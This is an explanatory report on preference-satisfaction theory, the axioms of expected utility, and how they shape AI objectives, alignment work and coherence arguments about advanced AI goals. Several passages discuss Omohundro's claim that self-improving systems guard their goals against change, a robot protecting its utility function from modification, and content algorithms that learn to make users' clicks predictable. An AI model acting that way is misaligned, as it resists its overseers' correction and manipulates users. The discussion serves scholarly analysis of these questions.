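# Preference satisfaction as a basis for artificial agents' goals, and the assumption that preferences are known

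## Preference satisfaction and the economist's rational agent

A preference ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee or a world without some disease above a world with it. The preference-satisfaction account of value holds that a person's good consists in things going the way that person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classes the account as welfarist, meaning that it locates all value in how well individuals' lives go. Of its two main rivals among welfarist theories, one measures welfare by material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, and the other by a state of mind such as happiness.

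Much of the preference-satisfaction account's appeal is that it avoids the problems with these rivals. Measuring welfare by material goods requires deciding how much shelter is worth in food, and measuring it by happiness can mean overruling people who care about something else more than happiness. The preference-satisfaction account leaves both judgments to the person concerned. People who disagree about whether money or leisure matters more can each do well by their own standard, without anyone first drawing up a list of good things.

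Economists had a more practical reason to like preference satisfaction. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people act for the sake of pleasure, but nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that social scientists should therefore limit themselves to comparisons of more and less. Preference, which had been a by-product of pleasure, became the basic notion.

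The simple version of the account has few defenders. People want things because of false information or out of spite, and it is hard to believe that getting such things always does them good. Most philosophers who hold the view therefore count only refined preferences, such as those a person would have after thinking calmly and with full information.

### Three jobs for one ranking

Economists use preferences to explain what people do, to say what makes them better off, and to say what it would be rational for them to do. Christoph Fehige's *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Social Theory, illustrates all three uses with a person who prefers health to illness. Her preference helps explain why she exercises, and it makes exercise sensible for her. On some moral views, her preference also makes it good for other people to promote her health.

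The jobs go together in that example, but not in a case from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics. Bonnie would like to go out with her friends, but she has promised to babysit, so she stays at home. In ordinary speech, she preferred to go out but kept her promise. An economist would say that she preferred to stay at home, because in economic models everything other than beliefs and practical constraints influences choice through preferences.

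The economist's ranking explains Bonnie's choice to babysit and counts it as rational, but it is a poor guide to her welfare. Someone who used the ranking to measure what is good for Bonnie, and wanted to do her a favour, would arrange for her to babysit more often. One can avoid that result by insisting that keeping a promise always benefits the person who keeps it, but this is a substantial claim about the good life and is not part of the theory of choice.

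In *Rational Fools* (1977), quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, summarise his idea of what should happen and describe his actual behaviour. A person with no use for distinctions between these three, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool".

The chapter with the Bonnie example responds by defining a preference more narrowly, as a "total" comparative evaluation that covers everything the agent considers relevant. Such an evaluation need not concern the agent's own advantage. Parents choosing shoes for a seven-year-old, for example, are thinking about the child's feet. This seems right as an account of what economists mean, and it preserves the role of preferences in explanation and in the theory of rationality. But it doesn't support using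 them to define welfare. If preferences can concern promises, children and distant hurricanes, a separate argument is needed to show that satisfying them makes the person's own life go better. Defining preference as a judgement about one's own welfare would be circular, since the account was supposed to define welfare by preference.

### A disposition to choose, or a comparative judgement

So far, this report has used "preference" in two senses. In one, to prefer x to y is to be disposed to choose x when y is also available. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed building economics on choices, without reference to mental states. His approach, revealed preference theory, requires that a shopper who ever chooses x when y is available never chooses y alone when both are available. When choices meet consistency conditions of this kind, an economist can construct a ranking from them.

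On the other reading, a preference is a state of mind in which the agent judges x to be better than y, all things considered. It leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs.

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defends the second reading with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo prefers eloping with Juliet to dying, but he takes poison because he wrongly believes she is dead. Eloping was still open to him, so if choice defined preference, he would have preferred death. A defender of revealed preference can reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term, defined by choice, and not in its everyday sense. The chapter answers that economists also need an agent's rankings of outcomes that the agent doesn't choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, whether Darcy proposes depends on how he ranks Elizabeth's acceptance against her refusal, although that choice is hers.

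Fehige points out that a mere tendency to act can hardly explain the action, which counts against the dispositional reading. But he adds that on a less behavioural reading, such as the judgement reading, much of what people do may not match their preferences. Some philosophers conclude that the right reading depends on the purpose, and that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unspecified.

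The two readings differ on what it means not to know one's own preference. On a strict dispositional reading, a person has a ranking for every pair of options they face, because they always do something, even if they only walk away. Not knowing one's preference then means being unable to predict one's own behaviour. If a preference is a comparative judgement, a person may not have made it yet, or may be mistaken about what it would be on reflection. The readings also differ on whether machines can have preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who take preferences to be states of mind deny that machines have them, but allow that a machine's behaviour can look like choice by a ranking. Below, a machine's preference means a disposition to choose, and a person's preference means a comparative judgement.

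### Utility and expected utility

Suppose Jill writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She can then number the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function. The numbers show where each option stands in her ranking and do not measure pleasure or usefulness. Jill picks the banana because she prefers it, not because it has more utility.

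Under risk, order alone is too little. The same chapter has Amy wondering whether to approach a lost dog. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she will return it to its owner, a 0.3 chance that it will run off, and a 0.1 chance that it will bite her and run off. To make the example definite, let returning the dog have a utility of 10, let a bite have −100, and let both walking past and seeing the dog run off have 0. The expected utility of approaching is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

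0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 6 − 10 = −4

Walking past gives 0, so Amy should walk past. If she minds a bite less, at −40, the sum becomes 6 − 4 = 2 and she should approach. She ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, but her decision changes because a bite is now less bad relative to the other outcomes.

Such numbers come from further comparisons. Suppose Marianne likes bread best, pineapples second and apples least, and that bread is assigned a utility of 1 and an apple 0. If she finds a pineapple for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives her bread with probability 0.7 and an apple otherwise, then a pineapple has utility 0.7. As on a thermometer, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but comparisons between differences are not. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that whenever an agent's preferences over gambles meet certain axioms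 of consistency, some utility function represents them in this way.

The method works only if Marianne has a point of indifference and can find it, or at least if her choices are consistent enough for an observer to find it.

### How AI took over the model

AI researchers needed a definition of intelligence and took one from economics. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman on the field's aim of building "a synthetic *homo economicus*", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. He finds the utility function in AI under many other names. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it is the reward function. In an image classifier, it is the loss function with the sign reversed, because training minimises expected error.

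The mathematics carried over well to artificial agents. But while an economist starts with a person who has preferences and looks for a function to summarise them, an engineer usually starts with the function, and the agent's behaviour follows from it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this arrangement the standard model of AI. According to his *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the idea that an intelligent action is one expected to achieve one's objectives goes back to Aristotle; later writers added probability and then utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern combined these in one axiomatic framework. In the standard model, "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". A route planner gets a cost function and a goal and finds the sequence of steps with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learner gets a reward function and learns the behaviour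 that produces the most reward over time. Control engineers and statisticians work in the same way.

Russell thinks the model is unworkable outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. His example is the algorithms that select content on social media, which designers typically set to maximise clicks or something similar. An algorithm can get clicks by showing people what they like or by making their clicking more predictable, and Russell argues that the algorithms learn to do the latter. He thinks the mistake was to take a definition of intelligence that is sound for humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and apply it to machines, which ought to pursue ours.

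The economic model also underlies much of the newer work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the dominant approach "preferentist" and attribute four theses to it: that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a machine aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a machine aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. They find that several of these assumptions underlie reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a system's outputs and then train the system to score well on it. They reject the preferentist approach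 and list many earlier critics, but judge that practice has yet to take the criticism into account. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also finds that alignment work still relies on rational choice theory and expected utility.

### Omohundro's argument

In the standard model, a designer gives the machine its utility function. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that the designer hardly matters, because self-improving systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions. He set out the steps in a conference talk and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

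He begins with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. For a sufficiently powerful system, these include changes to its own software. A faster algorithm helps the system for as long as it runs, so such improvements serve almost any goal. But an accidental change to the goal does damage for just as long. A system that can foresee this has reason to make its present goals explicit before it changes anything, even if its builders left them implicit in the code. Goals also conflict. A machine meant to play both chess and checkers needs a way to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function provides the weights.

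In the last step, Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standard. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem to show more generally that any agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser is open to losses with nothing in return. Market competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some rival is currently exploiting. A system that examines its own design can look for all possible weaknesses and remove them, as long as removal does not take too many resources. He concludes that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

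This argument rests on theory alone, and its last step is the weakest. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's claims, accepts that the theorem shows that agents that don't maximise expected utility can be exploited, but objects that it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. The paper may concede too much, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only derives a utility function from axioms. Separate arguments are needed to show that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off.

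The traveller can escape the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal produces a different consistent ranking, with a different city at the top. Avoiding the circle is a reason to adopt a consistent ranking, but it does not determine which one. Resolving the conflict "clarifies" the traveller's goal if there was already a real favourite beneath the confusion, and otherwise creates a new goal.

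### The machine's objective and the principal's preferences

Discussions of AI goals often conflate whether the machine knows its own objective with whether its principal, the person or group it is meant to serve, knows theirs. Omohundro's argument concerns the machine. Suppose the argument is correct, and a chess robot ends up with an exact, explicit utility function that it protects from any change. The robot's owner may still have wanted something else, or may never have decided how to weigh winning at chess against the damage the robot could do in the process.

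The reverse case is also possible. Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. He models this as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximize the human's payoff. In the basic version, only the human knows the payoff function. One could say that this robot knows its objective, which is to satisfy the human's preferences, but not the ranking it needs to choose an action. Russell mentions extensions in which the human does not know the ranking either.

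Difficulty in stating a preference is different from not knowing it. A cook can know which of two sauces she prefers but be unable to write down a formula for good sauce. A machine could work around this by offering her sauces to compare. If she tastes two sauces and still cannot tell which she prefers, asking her to compare them does not help.

### The known-preference assumption

Economists usually take preferences as "given", which *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defines as "known and fixed before individuals choose". The first part of this definition, the known-preference assumption, is that an agent can tell, for any two options, whether it prefers one or finds them equally good. Together with the claims that preferences are complete and consistent and that a rational agent acts to best satisfy them, this assumption forms a view that can be called micro-economic rationalism.

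The assumption separates the questions that economists want to study from other questions about decisions. The chapter does not present it as a law of rationality. People who deliberate about what they prefer are not irrational, and the chapter quotes a leading graduate textbook's admission that finding out one's own preferences takes work and serious reflection.

The assumption that preferences are known can fail in at least two ways. A person may have a ranking that she hasn't yet discovered because she lacks information or hasn't thought about it enough. Or she may have no ranking to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and no amount of reflection might settle the matter. In both cases, the person would say she doesn't know if asked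 which option she prefers.

An economist can tolerate such cases, because a shopper who does not know her own preferences merely falls outside the model or makes its predictions less accurate. A designer who has to specify a goal has less freedom to ignore them. Russell cites recommending medical treatments as a task with no precise objective. If a designer builds a program for this task on the standard model, the objective has to include a rate of exchange between months of life and days of pain. That rate is supposed to represent the patient's preference, or the designer's guess at it, but many patients could not say what they prefer before they fall ill. The designer has to enter a number anyway, and the program will optimise a guess as thoroughly as a considered judgement.

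## What the axioms of rational choice require, and whether self-knowledge is among them

The number such a designer enters is a utility, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem might help with a patient who cannot say what she prefers. That depends on what the theorem's conditions are and whether they include knowing one's own preferences.

### Seven requirements

No school of economists goes by the name of micro-economic rationalism. Textbooks state some of its requirements as axioms and rely on others without listing them. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, recalls Totrep, the "trade-off talking rational economic person", a character whom David Kreps put in a textbook to ease students into the mathematics. Described in full, an agent of this kind has preferences with seven properties:

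1. Completeness. Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This leaves no gaps in the ranking. "I can't compare them" is not an available answer, and it differs from "they are equally good".
2. Transitivity. An agent who likes cherries at least as much as blueberries, and blueberries at least as much as strawberries, likes cherries at least as much as strawberries. Together with completeness, this puts all the options on one line from worst to best.
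3. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. It also means that anyone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to death by slow torture, must accept some tiny risk of the torture for a chance at $100.
4. Independence. If two gambles differ in only one prize, the agent's preference between the gambles follows its preference between those prizes. The value of a gamble can then be a sum of separate contributions, one for each prize.
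5. Stability. The ranking stays the same over the period in question, so that choices at different times are evidence about a single ranking.
6. Givenness. The ranking exists before the agent starts to deliberate. The only thing left to work out is which available action leads to the highest-ranked result.
7. Knowledge. This is the known-preference assumption.

Economists also assume that the ranking does not depend on the wording of the options or on what else is available, and that the agent chooses the option it ranks highest among those it believes it can have.

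Transitivity concerns the preferences a person has at one time, so a change in preferences can be mistaken for a violation of it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Some considerations on rationality* describes someone who ranks one cigarette a day above not smoking, and not smoking above smoking heavily. After the first puff, the same person ranks heavy smoking first. If an observer pools choices from before and after, the preferences seem to form a cycle, although neither ranking contains one. Transitivity doesn't determine which of the two rankings should govern the decision to light up.

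Applied work often assumes still more. Mercado, in *Artificial Economics*, notes that economists describe their agents as merely consistent, while most of their models give those agents perfect foresight or, where there is risk, "rational expectations", meaning beliefs that match the true probabilities. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, call this a misuse of the word "rational", because people can act in their interest as they perceive it without perceiving it correctly. A similar point applies to self-knowledge, since people can act on the preferences they think they have without being right about them.

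Of the seven assumptions, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* makes its strongest case for transitivity as a requirement of rationality. If preferring x to y means judging x better, then transitivity follows from the logic of "better than", much as it does for "taller than". There is also an argument for independence. Suppose two gambles depend on the same coin toss and have the same prize on tails, but one has a better prize on heads. That gamble can do no worse than the other and may do better. Even so, the chapter reports cases in which people seem reasonable in violating independence. It finds nothing irrational in being unable to rank two options or in changing one's mind. It treats completeness and stability, like givenness and knowledge, mainly as limits on where the theory applies.

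### From a ranking to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses only the first four requirements, plus a rule for gambles whose prizes are themselves gambles. Suppose Peter tosses a coin. On heads he rolls a die, winning $7 for a six and $1 otherwise. On tails he draws from an urn with three red balls and one white, winning $7 for red and losing $1 for white. Under the rule, this is equivalent to a single gamble with an 11/24 chance of winning $7, a 10/24 chance of winning $1 and a 3/24 chance of losing $1. (The chapter's own calculation replaces each stage with its average winnings, which also assumes that Peter doesn't mind risking money.) The rule excludes a taste for gambling itself, since a person who enjoys the tosses and draws might prefer the two-stage game to a single gamble with the same odds.

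If an agent's preferences over gambles meet these conditions, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. In symbols, for outcomes a₁ to aₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is

p₁u(a₁) + p₂u(a₂) + … + pₙu(aₙ)

EconPort, an online economics handbook, calls this the expected utility property. Any other function that has this property and represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where a is positive.

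The method used to assign a utility to Marianne's pineapple also works for Ines, a patient with chronic pain in one hand. A complete cure gets utility 1, and losing the use of the hand gets 0. Her doctor describes an operation that either cures the hand or ruins it, and asks whether she would have it at various chances of success. She accepts at 95 per cent and refuses at 60. The doctor tries chances in between until, at 80 per cent, she finds the operation exactly as good as living with the pain, which therefore has utility 0.8. Suppose the same questions about a partial cure give it a utility of 0.9.

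The doctor can now predict choices that he never asked about. A drug offers an even chance of a partial cure or no change:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85

Ines should prefer the drug to an operation with an 83 per cent chance of success, but should prefer an operation with an 87 per cent chance to the drug. This follows mainly from independence, which lets the doctor replace "partial cure" with the gamble that Ines found equally good, and do the same for "no change". The drug then amounts to an 85 per cent chance of a cure and a 15 per cent chance of losing the hand, which he can compare directly with the operation. Continuity guarantees that there is a point where she switches from refusing a gamble to accepting it, and completeness guarantees that she has an answer to every question.

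But suppose Ines says "I don't know" to every chance between 75 and 85 per cent. Any utility in that range fits what she has told the doctor. At 0.75, the drug's expected utility is 0.825, so an operation with an 85 per cent chance of success is better. At 0.85, it is 0.875, so the drug is better. Her answers don't show whether she has an exact switching point that she can't find or has no such point. If she has none, the theorem doesn't apply. If she has one, the theorem applies because her ranking is complete, but it gives the doctor no way to find the number.

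### Savage and subjective probability

The doctor in the example supplied the probabilities, but nobody supplies them for a horse race or an election. In a 1950s book, Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. He started from a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts, as Gaifman and Liu explain in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. An act assigns a consequence to each state, as a bet on an election assigns a payment to each possible winner. If the preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, they determine a probability for the states and a utility for the consequences, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

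A person's choice between bets shows which event they think is more likely. Someone who would rather bet on the government falling than on it surviving, for the same prize, thinks it is more likely to fall. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to them either way. In Blume and Easley's statement of the theory, the utility of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

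That makes it awkward to treat ignorance of one's own preferences as just another kind of uncertainty about the world. Suppose one of the things Ines doesn't know is how much she would come to mind a useless hand. If this is a fact about the state, the same consequence is worth more in some states than in others. She can restore the condition by splitting the consequence into "losing the hand and adapting well" and "losing the hand and never getting over it", but then she has to compare those two. Savage's theory handles uncertainty about which consequence will occur, but it takes the ranking of finely described consequences for granted. (In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, probability and desirability both attach to propositions, which makes more room for such facts.)

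### An agent read as a pattern of choices

None of the axioms in either theorem concerns what an agent knows about itself. Each proof starts with a ranking and shows that a utility function exists. The ranking can belong to someone who has never reflected on it, or to a device that cannot reflect.

This is partly deliberate. The idea of deriving utilities from preferences over gambles goes back to Frank Ramsey, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, says that von Neumann rediscovered it. The textbook also traces economists' suspicion of measurable utility to the positivists, who wanted to rid science of claims that nobody could test. Savage accordingly defined preference by choice.

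In the proof that choices determine a ranking, a choice made in ignorance still counts as a preference. An option x ranks at least as high as y if the agent ever picks x from a set that also contains y. The ranking is complete because an agent offered only x and y takes one of them, and that one then ranks at least as high as the other. If Ines has no idea whether she wants an operation and points at one of two leaflets to end the appointment, her choice counts as a preference just as a considered decision would. If she points at the other leaflet next week, an observer who has seen only a few of her choices can't tell whether she is indifferent, is inconsistent or has changed her mind.

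On the choice-based reading, then, the axioms don't require an agent to know its own preferences. An observer can work out the ranking and the utilities even if the agent has access to neither. But Blume and Easley point out that the ranking only redescribes choices already made. If the agent faces a new set of options, its past consistency implies nothing about what it will choose. The prediction about Ines and the drug went beyond the observed choices only because the doctor assumed that the axioms also hold for choices nobody has observed.

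Economists have not quite settled whether the axioms of rational choice require self-knowledge. In their graduate textbook, Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green acknowledge how much work it takes to find out one's own preferences, but they also praise revealed preference because it needs no introspection. Both remarks make sense, but they refer to different notions of preference.

### A judgement the agent can consult

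According to Blume and Easley, economists in practice explain behaviour by motives. For example, an investor buys an asset because she expects its price to rise and wants to be richer tomorrow. Here the preference is a judgement that helps to produce her choice, which it can do only if she has some access to it when she chooses. On the judgement-based reading, then, an agent needs at least some self-knowledge.

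It needs much less than the known-preference assumption provides. The investor has to be able to compare the options in front of her when she faces them. She needn't have compared every other pair, and she may have made up her mind only a minute ago. Nor does she need to know the reasons behind her judgement. Blume and Easley cite a 1977 finding by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people explaining their decisions may have no access to the mental states that guided them. Such a person can still know that she wants the asset. She doesn't need to know her utility function either, and Blume and Easley call the view that the mind runs a procedure for maximising utility a straw man.

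On the judgement-based reading, it is hard to see how a preference could guide an agent's choice without her knowing it, and the axioms do not resolve this tension. Suppose Ines sincerely judges that she prefers the operation, but would prefer the drug if she thought about it for another week. If her preference is the judgement that guides her now, she prefers the operation and knows it. Where she has made no judgement, she has no preference yet, which leaves little room for unknown preferences. If her preference is instead what she would judge after the extra week, she can easily be unaware of it, but it isn't what moves her to sign the consent form. So a theorist who wants preferences to be both unknown and effective has to explain how a judgement can guide a choice before the agent has made that judgement. The obvious explanation is that Ines is already disposed to favour the drug once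 she considers the details, but this brings back the dispositional reading, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

### Running the theorem backwards

The proof derives utilities from choices, but an AI designer who follows the standard model starts with utilities and derives the program's choices from them. Those choices are automatically complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is, whereas a person needs some effort to choose coherently.

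The designer needs the utility function before there are any choices to derive it from. Naudé describes AI scientists as having to decide which decision theory to follow and how to implement it. Someone can answer both questions correctly and still not know what utilities to assign to outcomes.

Suppose a designer builds a program to advise Ines and guesses that living with her pain has utility 0.6, when her own answers would have put it at 0.8. For an operation with a 70 per cent chance of success, the program compares 0.7 with 0.6 and recommends surgery. By her own ranking, Ines should refuse, because 0.7 is less than 0.8. The program satisfies every axiom with either number, so no test of its consistency would reveal the mistake. If an economist derives a utility function from someone's choices, a wrong number leads to wrong predictions about that person. But a program behaves according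 to whatever number its designer chose, so the error appears only if someone compares the program with Ines.

A program with an explicit utility function can look up its ranking of any two outcomes on its list, so in a narrow sense it satisfies the known-preference assumption. This self-knowledge doesn't help if Ines couldn't have said whether the number should be 0.75 or 0.85. A system trained from data may not contain an explicit function. If it doesn't, anyone who wants to attribute a goal to it has to interpret its behaviour.

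### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Interpreting behaviour in this way is too easy, because even a wind-up toy that walks into a wall and keeps marching can be said to maximise utility. We can list every situation the toy could be in, including everything that has happened so far, and every movement it could make there. If we assign utility 1 to the movement the toy would in fact make in each situation and 0 to all the others, the toy maximises utility at every step. The same method works equally well for a chess champion or a falling stone. An even simpler version gives every outcome the same utility, which makes every choice a best choice.

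The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact against the idea that theorems about coherence show advanced AI will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, likewise argues that no record of behaviour can show an agent to be incoherent, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other.

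The recipe works because it describes outcomes in such detail that no two choices involve the same options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives a small example. Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which violates transitivity. But if "x when the alternative is y" is a different outcome from "x when the alternative is z", Jack's preferences concern four outcomes instead of three and no longer form a cycle. The preferences of Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, can be made consistent in the same way, since how much she values arriving in a city may depend on which city she has just left.

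A utility function of this kind doesn't explain anything, because it is no simpler than a complete record of what the agent would do. The doctor needed only four numbers, two of them fixed by convention, to predict Ines's choice between any two gambles over her four outcomes. But an agent that makes just 20 choices between two movements has more than a million possible histories, and the function may assign any number to any of them. Someone who has seen part of the record therefore can't use it to predict the rest.

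Shah's argument is valid, and it refutes the claim that the theorem alone shows that machines will have goals. It does not refute Omohundro, for instance, who began with a system that already acts to achieve a goal and asked what such a system would do to itself. The *Comment* accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She defends a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A pressure is weaker than a logical implication, and how much it affects a given system depends on how that system changes over time.

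### Limits on how outcomes may be described

The natural objection to the recipe is that it describes outcomes too finely. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* adopts this rule to keep the axioms from becoming trivial. Under the rule, if it isn't rational to care whether the alternative to x was y or z, Jack has only three options, and his preferences violate transitivity.

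Restrictions like this give the theory something to rule out. Describe the traveller's outcomes by the city she is in and the fuel in her tank, and let each leg of the journey use one unit. She leaves Memphis with a full tank and always drives on to a city that she prefers, fuel included. If a utility function represented her preferences, it would have to satisfy

u(Memphis, full) < u(Chicago, full − 1) < u(New York, full − 2) < u(Memphis, full − 3)

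But she also prefers more fuel to less in any given city, so u(Memphis, full) must be greater than u(Memphis, full − 3). No function meets both conditions. The contradiction depends on both premises, because an observer who didn't know that she valued fuel could conclude that she likes burning it.

Deciding which differences to allow is difficult. A rule that counted only physical end results would be too strict for people. Staying at home because one has promised to babysit may look the same from outside as staying at home for no reason, yet Bonnie can reasonably care about the difference. Broome's rule allows her to, but it relies on a view about what it is rational to care about. Economists usually present the theory of rational choice as purely formal, with nothing in it about what people should want. If the axioms need Broome's rule, or a similar one, to have any content, then the theory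 isn't purely formal.

It is also unclear how to apply the rule to machines. If a machine's preference is just a disposition to choose, there may be no fact about which differences it should rationally care about. In practice, the designer settles this by choosing which features of the world the program represents and scores. The program that advises Ines might have a single entry for living with the pain, whether she turned down an operation or never had the chance to have one. These may be quite different to Ines, because she could blame herself only in the first case.

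The claim that an agent "can be given a coherent objective" has little content until the outcomes are specified. If any description of them is allowed, the claim is true even of the wind-up toy. If they are fixed beforehand, the claim means that a single set of utilities fits all the agent's choices among gambles over them, which can be false and doesn't require the agent to know the utilities. Coherence is also easy to achieve for a person who is unsure of her preferences, but it reveals little about them. A designer could enter 0.75, 0.8 or 0.85 for Ines and get a coherent objective each time, and the axioms give no reason to choose one over another.

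The axioms do require that there be some number, because they include completeness. An agent that always acts will appear to have complete preferences to an observer who infers them from its choices. But Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, holds that an agent's judgements about its own welfare can be incomplete, and that an agent can violate completeness or transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off. If he is right, Ines could make no judgement between 75 and 85 per cent and be no worse off.

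## Whether an agent without a complete ranking can be exploited

The usual objection to Mandler's view is that someone could lead an agent with gaps in its ranking through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standard. Like Omohundro, many AI safety researchers have used this objection to predict that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies and therefore acquire a coherent objective. A strategy is dominated if it does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

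Support for the prediction comes from imagined series of trades called money pumps. They are a good argument against preferences that run in a circle, but philosophers disagree about whether any of them works against preferences with gaps.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, so after three swaps he has his original contract back and has lost $60.

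If the academic knew all three offers in advance, he would stop after the first swap. He can predict that he would accept the third, so accepting the second would in effect return him to the full professorship with $60 less. He would rather remain an assistant professor with $20 less, which he also prefers to his starting position. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first in this way is called backward induction.

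But the dean can change the order of the offers. He first asks for $20 to leave the original contract alone. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate professorship, and if the academic refuses again, for the assistant professorship, both for free. The academic would accept the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between being an associate and an assistant professor, and he would choose associate. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, so he pays. He could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing all three offers, but the third refusal would have gone against his preference.

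This version works on someone who knows what is coming. It assumes that the academic cares only about his post and his money, and not about whether the dean has exploited him. Gustafsson defends this assumption with a restriction on outcomes much like Broome's. He also thinks the likelihood of meeting such a dean is irrelevant, because rational preferences should not lead to a loss in any possible situation. That may be right for a theory of rationality, but a prediction that machines will lose their circular preferences needs something more, such as losses that the machines or their designers actually expect.

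### Gaps and the theorems

Incomplete preferences need not be cyclic. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose Clara prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as she would prefer eleven dollars to ten. If she still prefers neither after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap.

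Completeness rules out such gaps. Defenders of completeness have often said that "people, in the end, make choices", according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). Thornley thinks this is a bad argument because Clara might pick the egg arbitrarily without being indifferent. The mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, in a 1962 passage quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023).

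AI safety researchers cite several theorems as proof that agents must maximise expected utility or suffer losses. Thornley found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to an early paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility maximisation from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

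He seems to be right about the theorems. The remaining arguments are the money pumps, which rest on assumptions that one can reject. Completeness matters especially because Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume it. If his pump for completeness fails, the rest of his case for expected utility no longer applies to agents with incomplete preferences.

### Trading the egg for the album

The simplest money pump against gaps, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, has two trades. Clara starts with the egg (A). A dealer offers her the album (B) for it. If she accepts, he then offers her the egg minus one dollar (A−) for the album. Clara prefers A to A− and can't rank either against B. She has no preference against either trade, so she may make both. She then has the egg and a dollar less than if she had refused to trade.

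She doesn't have to do this. Thornley proposes that she never take anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg, so she won't accept the egg minus a dollar, and she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she has lost nothing by her own standard.

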